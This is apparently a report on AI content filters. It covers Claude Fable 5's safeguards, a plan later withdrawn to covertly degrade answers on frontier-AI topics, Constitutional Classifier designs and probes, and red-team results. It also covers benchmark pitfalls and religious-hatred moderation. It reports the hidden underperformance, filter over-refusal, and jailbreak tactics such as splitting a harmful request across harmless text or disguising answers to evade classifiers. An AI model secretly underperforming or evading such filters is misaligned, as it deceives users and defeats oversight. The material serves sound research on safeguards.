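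Anthropic had also planned a hidden action. When a request appeared to concern the development of frontier AI models, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The argument for hiding it has some force, because attackers do learn from visible blocks. But a user who can't tell when the filter has acted can't report a false alarm, and has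 reason to distrust every answer.

Even a visible switch to another model can cause confusion. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches in a separate log event, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to see which answers came from Opus 4.8.

#### Adjusting the filter after launch

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the added false alarms came from blocking help that users could already get elsewhere.

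Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Harmful and useful biology can look very similar. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Staff consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85% cut in biology switches. Raising the threshold could also have reduced false alarms, but it would have let through more of the dangerous requests that scored just above the old threshold.

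Users of the current Fable models can turn automatic switching off. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no substitute answer. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply begins. It limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, but it still charges users whose harmless biology questions trigger the filter.

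Handing the query to an older model works only when the danger depends on the model's ability. An older model may be unable to help design a virus, but it can write an insult about Hindus as well as a new one can. For hateful output, the substitute would need to be less likely to produce it, not less capable.

### Scoring while the text streams

A developer could keep false alarms near a tenth of a percent by running a large classifier on everything, but that is expensive. Anthropic reduced this cost in its work on Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules. These classifiers block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results don't carry over directly to hate speech.

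The first generation's reply classifier rescored the text after every token, so users could start reading before the reply was complete. But a 1,000-token reply gave the classifier 1,000 chances to stop it by mistake.

The system around the classifier can also fail. While testing a prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One attack that seemed to beat the classifier had only exploited this fault.

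In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on the prototype, 183 active participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The revised version, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and the longer list of permitted content, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

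In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded by these classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but over the next two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some advantages, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the fact that no one broke the prototype is weak evidence for a filter people could use, because the prototype refused nearly half of all requests.

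### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Later testing revealed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Because each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, attackers could evade them by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the generator disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

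Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then rechecks it together with the growing reply after each batch of tokens. The existing prompt classifier already did this well, so it needed no special training. But it was larger than the old reply classifier and now had to process every reply, so the new system cost 50% more to run.

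The systems were compared by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The more convincing evidence for the change is that it closes a known gap.

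### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

Most conversations are plainly harmless, and a costly classifier adds little by checking them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one, which decides whether to block. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f, then:

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

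In Anthropic's version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43% of what running the second stage on all traffic would use. About 77% of that went to the first stage, so the next saving had to come from the first stage.

A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage's threshold can be very low. It also needs to be, because the second stage never receives a harmful exchange that the first stage clears. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 92% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%. Likewise, if the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. In practice the second stage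 will probably do worse on the exchanges it receives than on ordinary traffic, because the first stage has already removed the easy cases.

The first stage can check for something other than harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage only checks whether a text is about biology, while the first stage of their own system looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check is simpler, but an attacker who disguises the topic may avoid the second stage.

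The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed. The updated second-stage classifier alone reduced computation by a factor of three.

### Reading the generator's internal activations

While a generator writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Normally the system uses these to choose the next token and then discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them:

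pₜ = σ( w · ψₜ + b )

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers at token t. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in w, sums the results with a constant b, and applies σ, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The sum before σ is called the logit, written zₜ below.

A probe adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the generator has already computed. For a generator with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

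A single odd token can produce a high score, so training uses the average logit over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. The 2025 method treated every beginning of a harmful reply as harmful. If a harmful and a harmless reply start with the same words, this pushes the score for those words towards 0.5, even though the words themselves are innocent. The probe's loss instead gives each position a different weight:

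L = Σ vₜ · BCE( y, σ(z̄ₜ) ), where vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summed over all positions s

BCE is binary cross-entropy and y is the label of the exchange. Suppose a harmful reply has two positions, an innocent opening with an average logit of −3 and a dangerous passage with +3. The dangerous passage gets about 99.8% of the weight, so a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless reply, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the loss is large. This suits a streaming filter, where one high score is enough to stop the reply.

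Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting, or reading fewer layers each made it worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

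Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the separate classifiers, which suggests it relied on different signals and made different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same exchanges they tested it on, which favours the combination, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

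The final system uses the probe to check everything. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier and then combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's score is 0.88 and the classifier's is 0.05, their logits are about 2 and −3. The final logit is about −0.2, which gives a score of about 0.44. The classifier has roughly halved the probe's score, but the system could still block this exchange if its threshold were low enough.

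### Results and outside attacks

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of every million, it would send about 55,000 to the second stage and block about 500. The table compares it with the earlier designs, with computation measured relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

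| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is a reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it is about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

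The final system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% that the table gives for the older design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different tests of differently trained classifiers. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, because some of the blocked queries may have been dangerous.

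Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is again too few to establish the exact rate, since the old rate would have produced about four in the same number of queries. These red-teamers had some advantages over earlier participants, including sample questions with their grading criteria and a top reward of $35,000.

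Participants in the same paid programme also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure therefore doesn't rule out success by a better-equipped attacker, and the main evidence offered for the final system is also that paid participants found no universal jailbreak.

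Tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers followed a similar pattern. A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic says the classifiers are meant to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

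## How filters are tested

Red-teaming shows whether a determined person can get past a filter, but not how often the filter misclassifies the texts it normally processes. To measure that, developers run the filter on labelled texts and count the false alarms and misses. When the results are misleading, the cause is usually the choice of texts or of the person or model that labelled them.

### Choosing the test examples

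The test labels have to use the same harm categories as the filter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and commercial filters on material from eight fields, including law, where the harms included forged documents and fabricated evidence. Microsoft's Azure filter caught 0.3% of the harmful legal texts. None of its main categories covers these harms, so that figure barely measures how well it detects the harms Microsoft built it to catch.

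A developer who writes both the policy and the test may produce a test that favors its own filter. CoPE, a classifier that takes a written policy as input, outperformed a rival by far more on its developers' own hate-speech test than on a public one. A fair compromise is to have outsiders label new texts according to the filter's written policy.

Test texts should date from after the classifier's training. Many developers instead set aside a random fifth of their data for testing, which works badly when the data contains families of near-copies. If a language model has turned one jailbreak into 1,000 variants, a random split puts about 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. A high score then shows only that the classifier has learned this jailbreak. Keeping whole families out of training, or splitting the data by date, gives a more accurate score.

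The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If they are all recipes and weather reports, a classifier that flags every mention of religion will raise no false alarms in the test. Kang and colleagues therefore made harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write a text that broke a particular rule, then used a second prompt to turn it into a text on the same subject that complied with the rule.

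### Why the judge must be someone else

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and its filter blocks 60 of the harmful ones. If the developer then uses the same classifier, at the same threshold, to count the harmful replies that reached users, the count will be zero, because the filter has already blocked every reply the classifier would flag. An independent judge would find 40. The classifier's count would still be zero if the filter had blocked only one harmful reply.

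A partly independent judge causes a milder version of the same error. To test the filters on its ChatGPT Images 2.0 model, OpenAI used an automated grader that reasons at length and judges each image ten times. The consensus decides which images break the rules, and OpenAI then calculates the share of those caught by the prompt check, by the image check, and by at least one of the two. Ten judgements reduce random errors, but if the grader doesn't recognise a hateful symbol, it will probably miss it all ten times. The image is then left out of the calculation, and the filter's measured recall is higher than it should be.

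Human judges also have blind spots, and people of different faiths can disagree about the right label. A separate judge is useful because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the filter's.

Test examples can also be biased against a classifier. Suppose classifiers A and B each catch 90% of attacks and make their mistakes independently. A team collects 100 attacks that A missed. A scores zero on this set by construction, while B catches about 90. If the team had collected attacks that B missed, the scores would be reversed. The zeros in the 2019 Facebook results arose this way. Such a set is useful for retraining A or comparing later versions of A. To compare A with B, the team needs attacks collected without using either classifier.

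### Area under the precision–recall curve

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, so one classifier can look better than another just because its makers chose a more suitable threshold. The area under the precision–recall curve, which OpenAI used for its 2022 system, avoids this by covering every threshold. A common way to calculate it is to sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest and average the precision at each harmful text.

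Suppose a classifier ranks six texts from highest to lowest score in this order: harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless. A threshold just low enough to include the first harmful text gives a precision of 1 out of 1. For the second it is 2 out of 2, and for the third it is 3 out of 4, because one harmless text ranks above it. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average of these three values, (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or about 0.92.

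If harmless texts were ten times as common but got the same scores as before, ten of them would rank above the third harmful text. The precision at that text would fall to 3 out of 13, and the area would fall to about 0.74, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Areas from two test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets contain similar shares of harmful text.

Kang and colleagues did not report this measure. One good reason is that some commercial filters return a verdict without a score. They also doubt that a guard model's word probabilities are calibrated, but this is a weaker reason because the measure uses only the order of the scores. They instead report F1 at each filter's usual settings, which partly reflects where the filter's makers set the threshold.

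### Expected calibration error

The threshold rule based on the costs of false alarms and misses does need calibrated scores. Expected calibration error measures how far they are from that. For a yes-or-no decision, the classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose, so a text with a harm score of 0.05 gets the verdict "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95. The tester sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, often ten, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

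ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |, summed over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. For example, 100 decisions might fall into two bins. In the first, 60 decisions have an average confidence of 0.95, but 48, or 80%, are right. In the second, 40 decisions have an average confidence of 0.65, and 24, or 60%, are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which means that confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average.

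A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. If half the test examples are harmful, a classifier that ignores the text and labels everything harmless with a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero.

### General-purpose models and guards on the same texts

Researchers usually report these measures one benchmark at a time, with different prompts and labels, which makes it hard to compare models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) puts seven public benchmarks into a single format. Each contributes about 200 texts, half harmful and half harmless, and every model either flags a text or leaves it alone. To check the converted labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 texts without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

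The study compares six general-purpose models with four guard models. The table shows the six general-purpose models and a newer OpenAI model that Hu ran for reference.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
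| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (reference) | 9.7% | 19.4% | – |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, while OLMo-2-7B lets more than half of the harmful texts through. Both Llama and Mistral flagged a harmless text in which the writer describes how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo passed a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The open models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between them matter more than any single figure.

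Calibration error alone is also a poor measure of how well a filter works. OLMo's is almost the lowest of the six, but its miss rate is by far the highest. An average calibration error can also obscure large differences between harmful and harmless texts. Llama's error is 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it assigns very high confidence to its false alarms.

All four guards had lower false-positive rates than the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%, though Llama's rate of 84.8% raises that average considerably. The other five models in the table average about 22%. The guards were also better calibrated on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, with an average error of 0.13 against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's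 misses fall outside the four kinds of harm Google trained it to catch, so someone who wants to filter only those four could still choose it.

#### Correcting overconfidence

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides each logit by a constant T, which the developer fits on labelled examples:

corrected score = σ( logit ÷ T )

Hu fitted a T of 9.0 for Llama. A score of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6, and dividing by 9 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a score of 0.62. Dividing by T cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It does not change any verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 or the order of the texts, so Llama still flags nearly everything. But it helps a developer who wants a threshold such as 0.05 to correspond to a 5% chance that a text is harmful. Because half the texts Hu used to fit T were harmful, the scores would still need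 Elkan's correction for the base rate in live traffic.

Temperature scaling also can't improve the choice of texts to send to a human, because it leaves their order the same. To test this choice, Hu removed the half of each model's decisions in which it was least confident. Gemma's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3%. OLMo's was still 24.7%, because its confidence was high on many of its misses. No company could have people read half of its traffic, but the comparison shows for which models low confidence roughly indicates where errors are likely.

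The format of the question also mattered. Rewording the instruction changed whether a model leaned toward false alarms or misses in only one of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that leaning in four, all with Gemma or OLMo. Developers who use such a model as a classifier should test it with the exact prompt they will deploy.

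#### Which model is cheapest

Hu combines the two kinds of error into one cost per text:

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

π is the base rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a base rate of 5% and equally bad errors, OLMo costs 0.12 and Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.18. If a miss is ten times as bad, OLMo costs 0.36 and Qwen 0.22. Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when harm is rare. Yet having no filter at all would cost only 0.05 in the first case, less than either model, so OLMo wins there mainly because it does so little. In the second case no filter would cost 0.50, and both models are worth having.

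### Whether the model applies the stated rule

High accuracy on a benchmark is compatible with ignoring the policy, as Li, Zhao and Xiao found when they deleted rules and the verdicts stayed the same. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, kept the text fixed and changed the criterion instead. They used three:

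- **Appearance:** the text contains prominent offensive wording.
- **Intention:** the author endorses or urges harm, and isn't just quoting or criticising it.
- **Demonstration:** the text itself contains usable methods, or detail vivid enough to imitate.

A question about how to commit murder and get away with it is harmful under the intention criterion but harmless under the demonstration criterion, because it asks for instructions without supplying any. A model that only recognizes danger in general will flag the question under both criteria, as Llama-3.1-70B did.

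Existing datasets have no separate labels for the three criteria, so the team had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, approval of the act and procedural steps, without showing it the criteria. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into labels. For instance, a text counts as a harmful demonstration if it scores above 3 for theme of harm and above 4 for either procedural steps or vivid detail.

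Four models judged texts from four public datasets, one criterion at a time. The most informative texts are harmful under one criterion and harmless under another, because a model that gives the same answer both times must get one wrong. The table shows how often each model got both answers right on texts whose labels differ between the intention and demonstration criteria. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

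| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's 2022 data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

On ToxicChat's original labels, which combine every kind of harm into one category, the same models were 90% to 94% accurate. Ordinary accuracy can also be misleading when a filter is tested on a single criterion. On X-Sensitive, GPT-5.2 was 97% accurate at judging demonstration but missed 80% of the harmful texts. Harmful texts were so rare that these misses barely lowered its accuracy.

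The labels come from applying hand-chosen cut-offs to a model's ratings, so labelling errors could account for some of the shortfall. To check the labels, five people with research experience in language processing labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the derived labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. At those rates, at most about 18% of the intention–demonstration pairs contain a wrong label, far too few to explain the results in the table. However, the check pooled all four datasets, so the labels could be less accurate on one of them, and the very low ToxicChat scores deserve the most caution.

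The models partly followed the criterion. On Civil Comments, when appearance and intention called for different labels, Gemini got both labels right in 72% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 74%. The models can often distinguish ugly words from a harmful purpose, but they struggle to distinguish a harmful purpose from usable help. A filter meant to stop only dangerous instructions could therefore block many people who have only said something alarming. The team did not test CoPE, whose training targets this weakness.

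### One set of legal texts, very different guards

Poly-Guard, which is unrelated to the multilingual guard model PolyGuard, takes over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published policies, including bar associations' guidance on AI. It contains more than 100,000 examples generated from these policies. The filter with the highest recall on the legal texts is a poor choice for filtering them.

Because each harmful text has a harmless counterpart, the two classes should be about equal in size. In that case the false-positive rate f follows from recall r and F1:

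f = 2r ÷ F1 − 1 − r

For Llama Guard 2 this gives 2 × 0.866 ÷ 0.622 − 1 − 0.866, or about 0.92. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

| Filter, on legal texts | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.6% | 62.2 | about 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 56.6 | about 67% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 74.3% | 80.2 | about 11% |
| WildGuard | 63.8% | 76.4 | about 3% |
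| Granite Guardian (5B) | 50.7% | 66.8 | about 1% |

On legal texts, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of all 19 filters, but it also flagged about nine in ten harmless texts. The same calculation gives it a false-positive rate of 8% to 10% on texts about human resources, so it seems to react to legal subject matter rather than flag everything. The smaller ShieldGemma and OpenAI's older text filter caught none of the harmful legal texts, so a false-positive rate near zero would not show that they work well.

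F1 can also give very different filters nearly the same score. On a test where half the texts are harmful, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7. The larger Granite Guardian scores 66.8 while flagging about half of the harmful texts and almost none of the harmless ones. A law office would find the first filter useless but might be happy with the second. Readers of a results table therefore need both recall and the false-positive rate.

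### From the test set to live traffic

A filter's precision falls as harmful content becomes rarer, so benchmarks in which half the examples are harmful make precision look far better than it will be in use. With its error rates on Safety-Flag, GPT-5.4 mini would have a precision of 89% on a balanced test, but only 1.4% at the base rate OpenAI once found for hate.

The figure for live traffic would probably be higher, because most live traffic is easy and benchmarks contain an unusual number of difficult harmless texts. A benchmark of this size can't show how much higher. Safety-Flag has about 700 harmless texts, so a filter that wrongly flags one harmless text in 2,000 would most likely raise no false alarms on it, and neither would a filter five times better. Only a large sample of live traffic can distinguish the two filters.

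OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card reports offline and online evaluations separately and has a section on interpreting online precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by users that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. A company can't work out from this ratio alone what share of its own flags will be correct, because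 doubling precision could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Companies that tried the classifier early measured different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. This figure is the precision in live use for those flags only, and a lower threshold would normally reduce it. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

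Live testing can't measure recall when reviewers see only flagged images. Comparing a new tool with an old one doesn't help, since the comparison won't reveal harmful images that both miss. To measure recall, a developer needs a collection of confirmed cases. OpenAI had access to past cases through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Those cases revealed a serious weakness in the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. At those rates, it would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images in the first group and 97 to 155 in each of the others. An overall recall figure would have hidden this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for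 publishing the numbers, and note that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better because their makers publish no such cards.

### When the test has entered the training data

Developers collect training data wherever they can find it, so the texts of a public benchmark, which are easy to download, can end up in that data. A high score may then only show that the classifier has memorised the benchmark's answers. It no longer shows how well the classifier will handle new texts, which is the purpose of the test.

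Some overlap between training data and benchmarks is documented. WildGuard and Aegis, two of the guards in Hu's comparison, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, so Hu reported those results separately. Overlap is much harder to find when a developer trains on translations or paraphrases of the test texts, or on new examples that a language model wrote in their style, because a search for exact copies will miss them. Developers can also make a benchmark less reliable without training on it, by trying 20 versions of a classifier and releasing the one that scores best.

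Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing good classifiers from better ones. OpenAI tested six of its recent models on the moderation dataset it released with its 2022 system. All six had F1 scores between 78.7% and 82.9%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard tied with the version six times its size. The models may have memorised test examples through contamination, or they may have reached a limit set by errors and ambiguities in the labels. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

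A filter that scores well on Poly-Guard today may have trained on its examples, which have been free to download since 2025. A developer can check for this by writing new texts under the original instructions, having people label them under the same policy, and comparing the filter's scores on the old and new texts. A large drop on the new texts suggests memorisation, provided they are no harder than the old ones. The developer then has to keep the new set private so that filters can't be trained on it.

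## Telling religious discussion from religious hatred

Religion is a hard subject for an output filter because people who discuss a faith and people who hate its followers use many of the same words. A filter that reacts to those words can block a Jewish family's history or a Muslim's question about fasting, while one that reacts only to abusive wording will pass politely worded contempt for Jews or Muslims.

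### Five kinds of text

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a faith | "Catholics receive ashes at the start of Lent." |
| Criticism or satire of a doctrine | "Papal infallibility is a very convenient belief for popes." |
| Quoted hatred | "The sign said 'No Catholics', and my grandmother never forgot it." |
| Attack on believers | "Catholics are too stupid to vote." |
| Hatred without a slur | "This was a nice street before the church opened." |

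OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy treats the first and third as harmless and the fourth as a derogatory stereotype. The second isn't hateful under its rules either, because it attacks a doctrine, and the taxonomy defines hateful content as an attack on a group or its members. The joke about popes may still hurt a devout Catholic more than the crude insult does.

The fifth sentence could come from someone who dislikes Catholics or from someone who dislikes church bells. Its wording doesn't show which, so a classifier can't reliably label it from the sentence alone. An output filter that also reads the prompt is more likely to label it correctly, since the user may have asked the generator for a complaint about Catholic neighbours.

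### Where policies and laws draw the line

UNESCO's definition of hate speech, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, covers attacks on people because of who they are, including their religion. Like OpenAI's taxonomy, it does not cover attacks on religious beliefs themselves.

Other policies protect the beliefs too. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic language models that scores how well an answer fits the local culture. It gives the top score to answers that strongly respect religious and cultural expectations or uphold religious values, and to neutral text on subjects that aren't sensitive. A courteous argument for atheism could therefore get a lower score even if it insults no one.

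Laws differ even more between countries. In England and Wales, a 2006 statute makes it a crime to stir up religious hatred with threatening words, but expressly protects ridicule and insult of religions and their practices. Pakistan's penal code allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad. In the United States, the Constitution also protects most verbal attacks on believers, unless they are something like a threat or incitement to violence.

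The joke about popes is therefore ordinary comment in one country, while a similar joke about a different religious figure is a capital crime in another. A company that sells one filter everywhere has to choose one standard or let each customer set its own. Classifiers that take a written policy as input make the second option practical, including for customers whose policy is a blasphemy law.

### Avoiding the subject

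A developer can try to avoid these choices by keeping the generator away from religion altogether. In 2020 Xu and colleagues tested this on Facebook's experimental chatbot with a topic classifier, which identifies what a message is about instead of whether it is harmful. They trained the classifier on messages from Reddit forums on politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, labelling each message with its forum's subject. When the classifier detected one of these subjects in the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot proposed a new subject.

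Forum labels are easy to collect but imprecise, since people on a religion forum also talk about other things. To check the classifier, the team paid pairs of people to discuss the five subjects and collected 1,811 messages. The classifier recognised religion with a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 86.7%. Its precision would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, because every conversation in the set was on one of the five subjects. The figure reflects how often the classifier mistook something like politics for religion, but not how often it would mistake small talk for religion.

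The team also ran their ordinary safety classifier on the same messages, and it flagged only 9.6% of them. Most discussion of sensitive topics is inoffensive, so a classifier for offensive content and a classifier for sensitive topics flag largely different messages.

Avoidance made the bot safer. Under attack, the topic classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 73.3%, a smaller gain than the safety classifier's. Adding the topic classifier to the team's best safety classifier raised the share from 94.4% to 96.6%, or four more replies out of 180. But the bot then changed the subject in 4.8% of its turns in friendly conversation, up from 0.3%.

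When people compared conversations, they preferred the unfiltered bot to the one with the topic classifier by 63 to 37. This is weaker evidence against avoiding topics than it seems, because a bot with both the topic classifier and the ordinary safety classifier changed the subject just as often, 8.0% of the time, yet tied with the unfiltered bot at 50 to 50. Xu and colleagues say they don't know why. They still preferred the safety classifier alone for real use, which seems right, especially for religion. A bot with the topic classifier could respond to a question about a funeral rite by changing the subject to something unrelated, such as Cheetos, which is one of the replacement subjects in their published examples.

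Newer chatbots can avoid religion less visibly, by leaving it out of their answers. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measures this with everyday ethical questions. An answer gets full marks if it mentions any religion, religious practice such as prayer, or religious leader. The bar is deliberately low, and because the test measures only omission, even an answer that insulted an imam would pass.

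### Balanced answers instead

Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021) argued in *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* that changing the subject is safe but evasive, and that a bot can discuss a divisive topic neutrally. When the topic classifier from Facebook's experiment detected politics, their bot replied with a relevant passage from Wikipedia instead of changing the subject.

A separate classifier judged 16.2% of this bot's replies to slanted political messages to be highly partisan, compared with 47.9% for the same bot without the change. In 60 paired comparisons, people preferred the factual bot for a long conversation 61.7% of the time against the unchanged version and 75% of the time against another chatbot. The first result, 37 wins out of 60, isn't enough to rule out luck. People also found the factual bot less human than the unchanged one.

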